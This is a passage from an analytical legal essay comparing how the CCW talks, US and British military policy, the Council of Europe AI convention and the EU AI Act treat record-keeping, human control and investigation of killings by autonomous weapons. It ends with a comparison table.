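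The group also disagreed about which law the weapons must comply with. Bangladesh and Panama wanted a general reference to international law, which would include human rights. Israel wanted to refer only to the law of war, because the broader phrase could bring in obligations from other bodies of law. The chair later described the agreed standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict". Because the right to life still applies in war, a lawyer could argue that this phrase includes the duty to investigate, though Israel would presumably disagree.

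The text does not cover police killings, because the CCW applies to armed conflict. Its parties expressly excluded riots and isolated violence when they extended it to civil wars in 2001. The ICRC warned in its working paper that police might still acquire autonomous weapons built to attack people, and that police use of them would probably be incompatible with human rights law. It proposed banning weapons that a person's presence or approach can trigger. Such a ban would cover the sentry gun that killed the farmer, regardless of how good its log was.

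### The Review Conference of November 2026

The elements then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. On 29 October, 163 states had voted for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, with nine abstentions. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can block a treaty.

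The conference ended a day late, on 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, the parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is finished.

The United States favoured voluntary norms over new prohibitions. At the September meeting it had asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about how they apply the law of war to these weapons. Russia argued that existing law covers them. It agreed that human control is important for obeying that law, but wanted each state to choose the form of control.

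Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Before the conference they had proposed finishing a draft within a year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward.

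The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked for more than any of the drafts contained. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Türk called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The second ban would cover many opaque weapons. The new mandate leaves the expert group free to consider it, but the group would need the United States and Russia to agree.

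### American and British military policy

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued on 25 January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The United States has explained that a commander can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, without manually controlling each attack.

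The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming objects are exempt, but a sentry gun that attacked people by itself would need approval. A law passed in December 2023 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which makes it harder for suppliers to forbid autonomous attacks.

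One of the Pentagon's five AI principles, adopted in 2020, is that AI should be "traceable". Relevant personnel must understand the technology, and the methods, data sources and design documents must be transparent and auditable. This commits the department to auditability, but mostly of how engineers built the software. The principle does not require anyone to save what a weapon detected before a particular attack, and the department's own staff do the auditing. If the gun killed the farmer, investigators might learn from the design documents that its training data contained few pictures of tools, but not whether it had misidentified the pipe as a rifle.

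More than fifty states have endorsed similar wording in the 2023 US political declaration on military AI, which asks for documentation that "relevant defense personnel" can audit. The declaration is not binding and gives independent investigators no access.

British policy is similar in substance. In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepted that people can provide this by setting limits in advance. The ministry thought real-time supervision could needlessly hinder some fast defensive systems. The policy also requires the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways to make this possible. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, set out how defence organisations should apply the policy and required them to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

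The Pentagon issued its directive to reduce the risk of unintended attacks, and Britain adopted its policy to make military AI effective and trusted. Neither government bases its rules on the duty to investigate killings. Both documents apply to the armed forces, including in peacetime, but not to ordinary police.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its reason for requiring records is much closer to the argument from investigation. Article 14, on remedies, requires parties to ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be enough for those people to contest a decision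 that the system made or substantially influenced.

The family of someone killed could hardly contest the decision in the ordinary sense, but they could use the same information to argue that the killing was unlawful. The convention therefore supports the idea that a state must create evidence in advance so that someone can later enforce a human right. However, it does not mention killings or weapons, and it lets each state decide what information is relevant.

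The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. According to the explanatory report, the convention does cover ordinary policing as long as national security is not at stake. A police force that armed a robot would therefore come under Article 14, but a government might try to avoid that article by describing the same robot on a border as a national security measure.

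The convention comes into force a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It binds only those that ratify it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding regulation adopted in 2024, has the most specific rules on records. AI systems it classes as high-risk must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the manufacturer and the organisation using the system must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The inquest into Pearse Jordan's death took much longer than that, although police who knew of an inquiry would have other legal reasons to preserve evidence.

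The Act also requires the manufacturer of a high-risk system to report to the authorities within ten days if the system may have caused a death. The manufacturer must tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Regulators can demand the logs, but the family of the person who died has no general right to see them. For police systems, the regulator is usually the data protection authority, which is independent of the police.

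People must be able to oversee a high-risk system, ignore its output and stop it, but they need not approve each output unless the system identifies people remotely by their face or other physical features. In that case, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This resembles human control over each decision, and would matter if a police weapon searched for a wanted person. But national lawmakers can exempt the police from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate.

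The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, so the Act could apply to an army's sentry gun if police borrowed it for ordinary law enforcement. The gun would still have to fall within a high-risk category, and the Act has none for armed robots. The police categories cover tasks such as assessing evidence or predicting reoffending. A border gun is more likely to be covered, because one category includes systems that detect people during border control. As an unintended result, the Act might require a log of the farmer's death but not of a hostage-taker's death in a city.

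The rules for these categories were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Public authorities also have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply, so a gun already in service could be exempt from the logging rules for several years.

### Four questions compared

| Text | Are records mandatory? | Who may see them? | Must a person decide each attack? | Does it apply outside war? |
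|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group's elements | The July 2026 draft required traceability; the agreed version may not | No known right of access for outsiders | No | No |
| US military policy | Yes, on how the system was developed | Relevant defence personnel | No | To the military, not the police |
| British military policy | Systems must be understandable, but there is no detailed logging rule | Relevant people in defence | No | To the military, not the police |
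| Council of Europe convention | Yes, if the system could significantly affect human rights | Authorised bodies and, where appropriate, those affected | No | Yes, except national defence and, if a state chooses, national security |
| EU AI Act | Yes, automatic logs for high-risk systems | The manufacturer, the user and regulators | No, though two people must confirm some biometric matches | Yes, except purely military, defence or security uses |

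An armed police robot could fall outside both the military texts, which do not cover the police, and the civilian texts, which cover the police but do not discuss weapons. The general comments of the African Commission and the UN Human Rights Committee partly address this problem for policing and protests, but they are not binding. A European government that wanted investigators to have a police weapon's records would be safest passing its own law, because it could not count on the AI Act to require those records.
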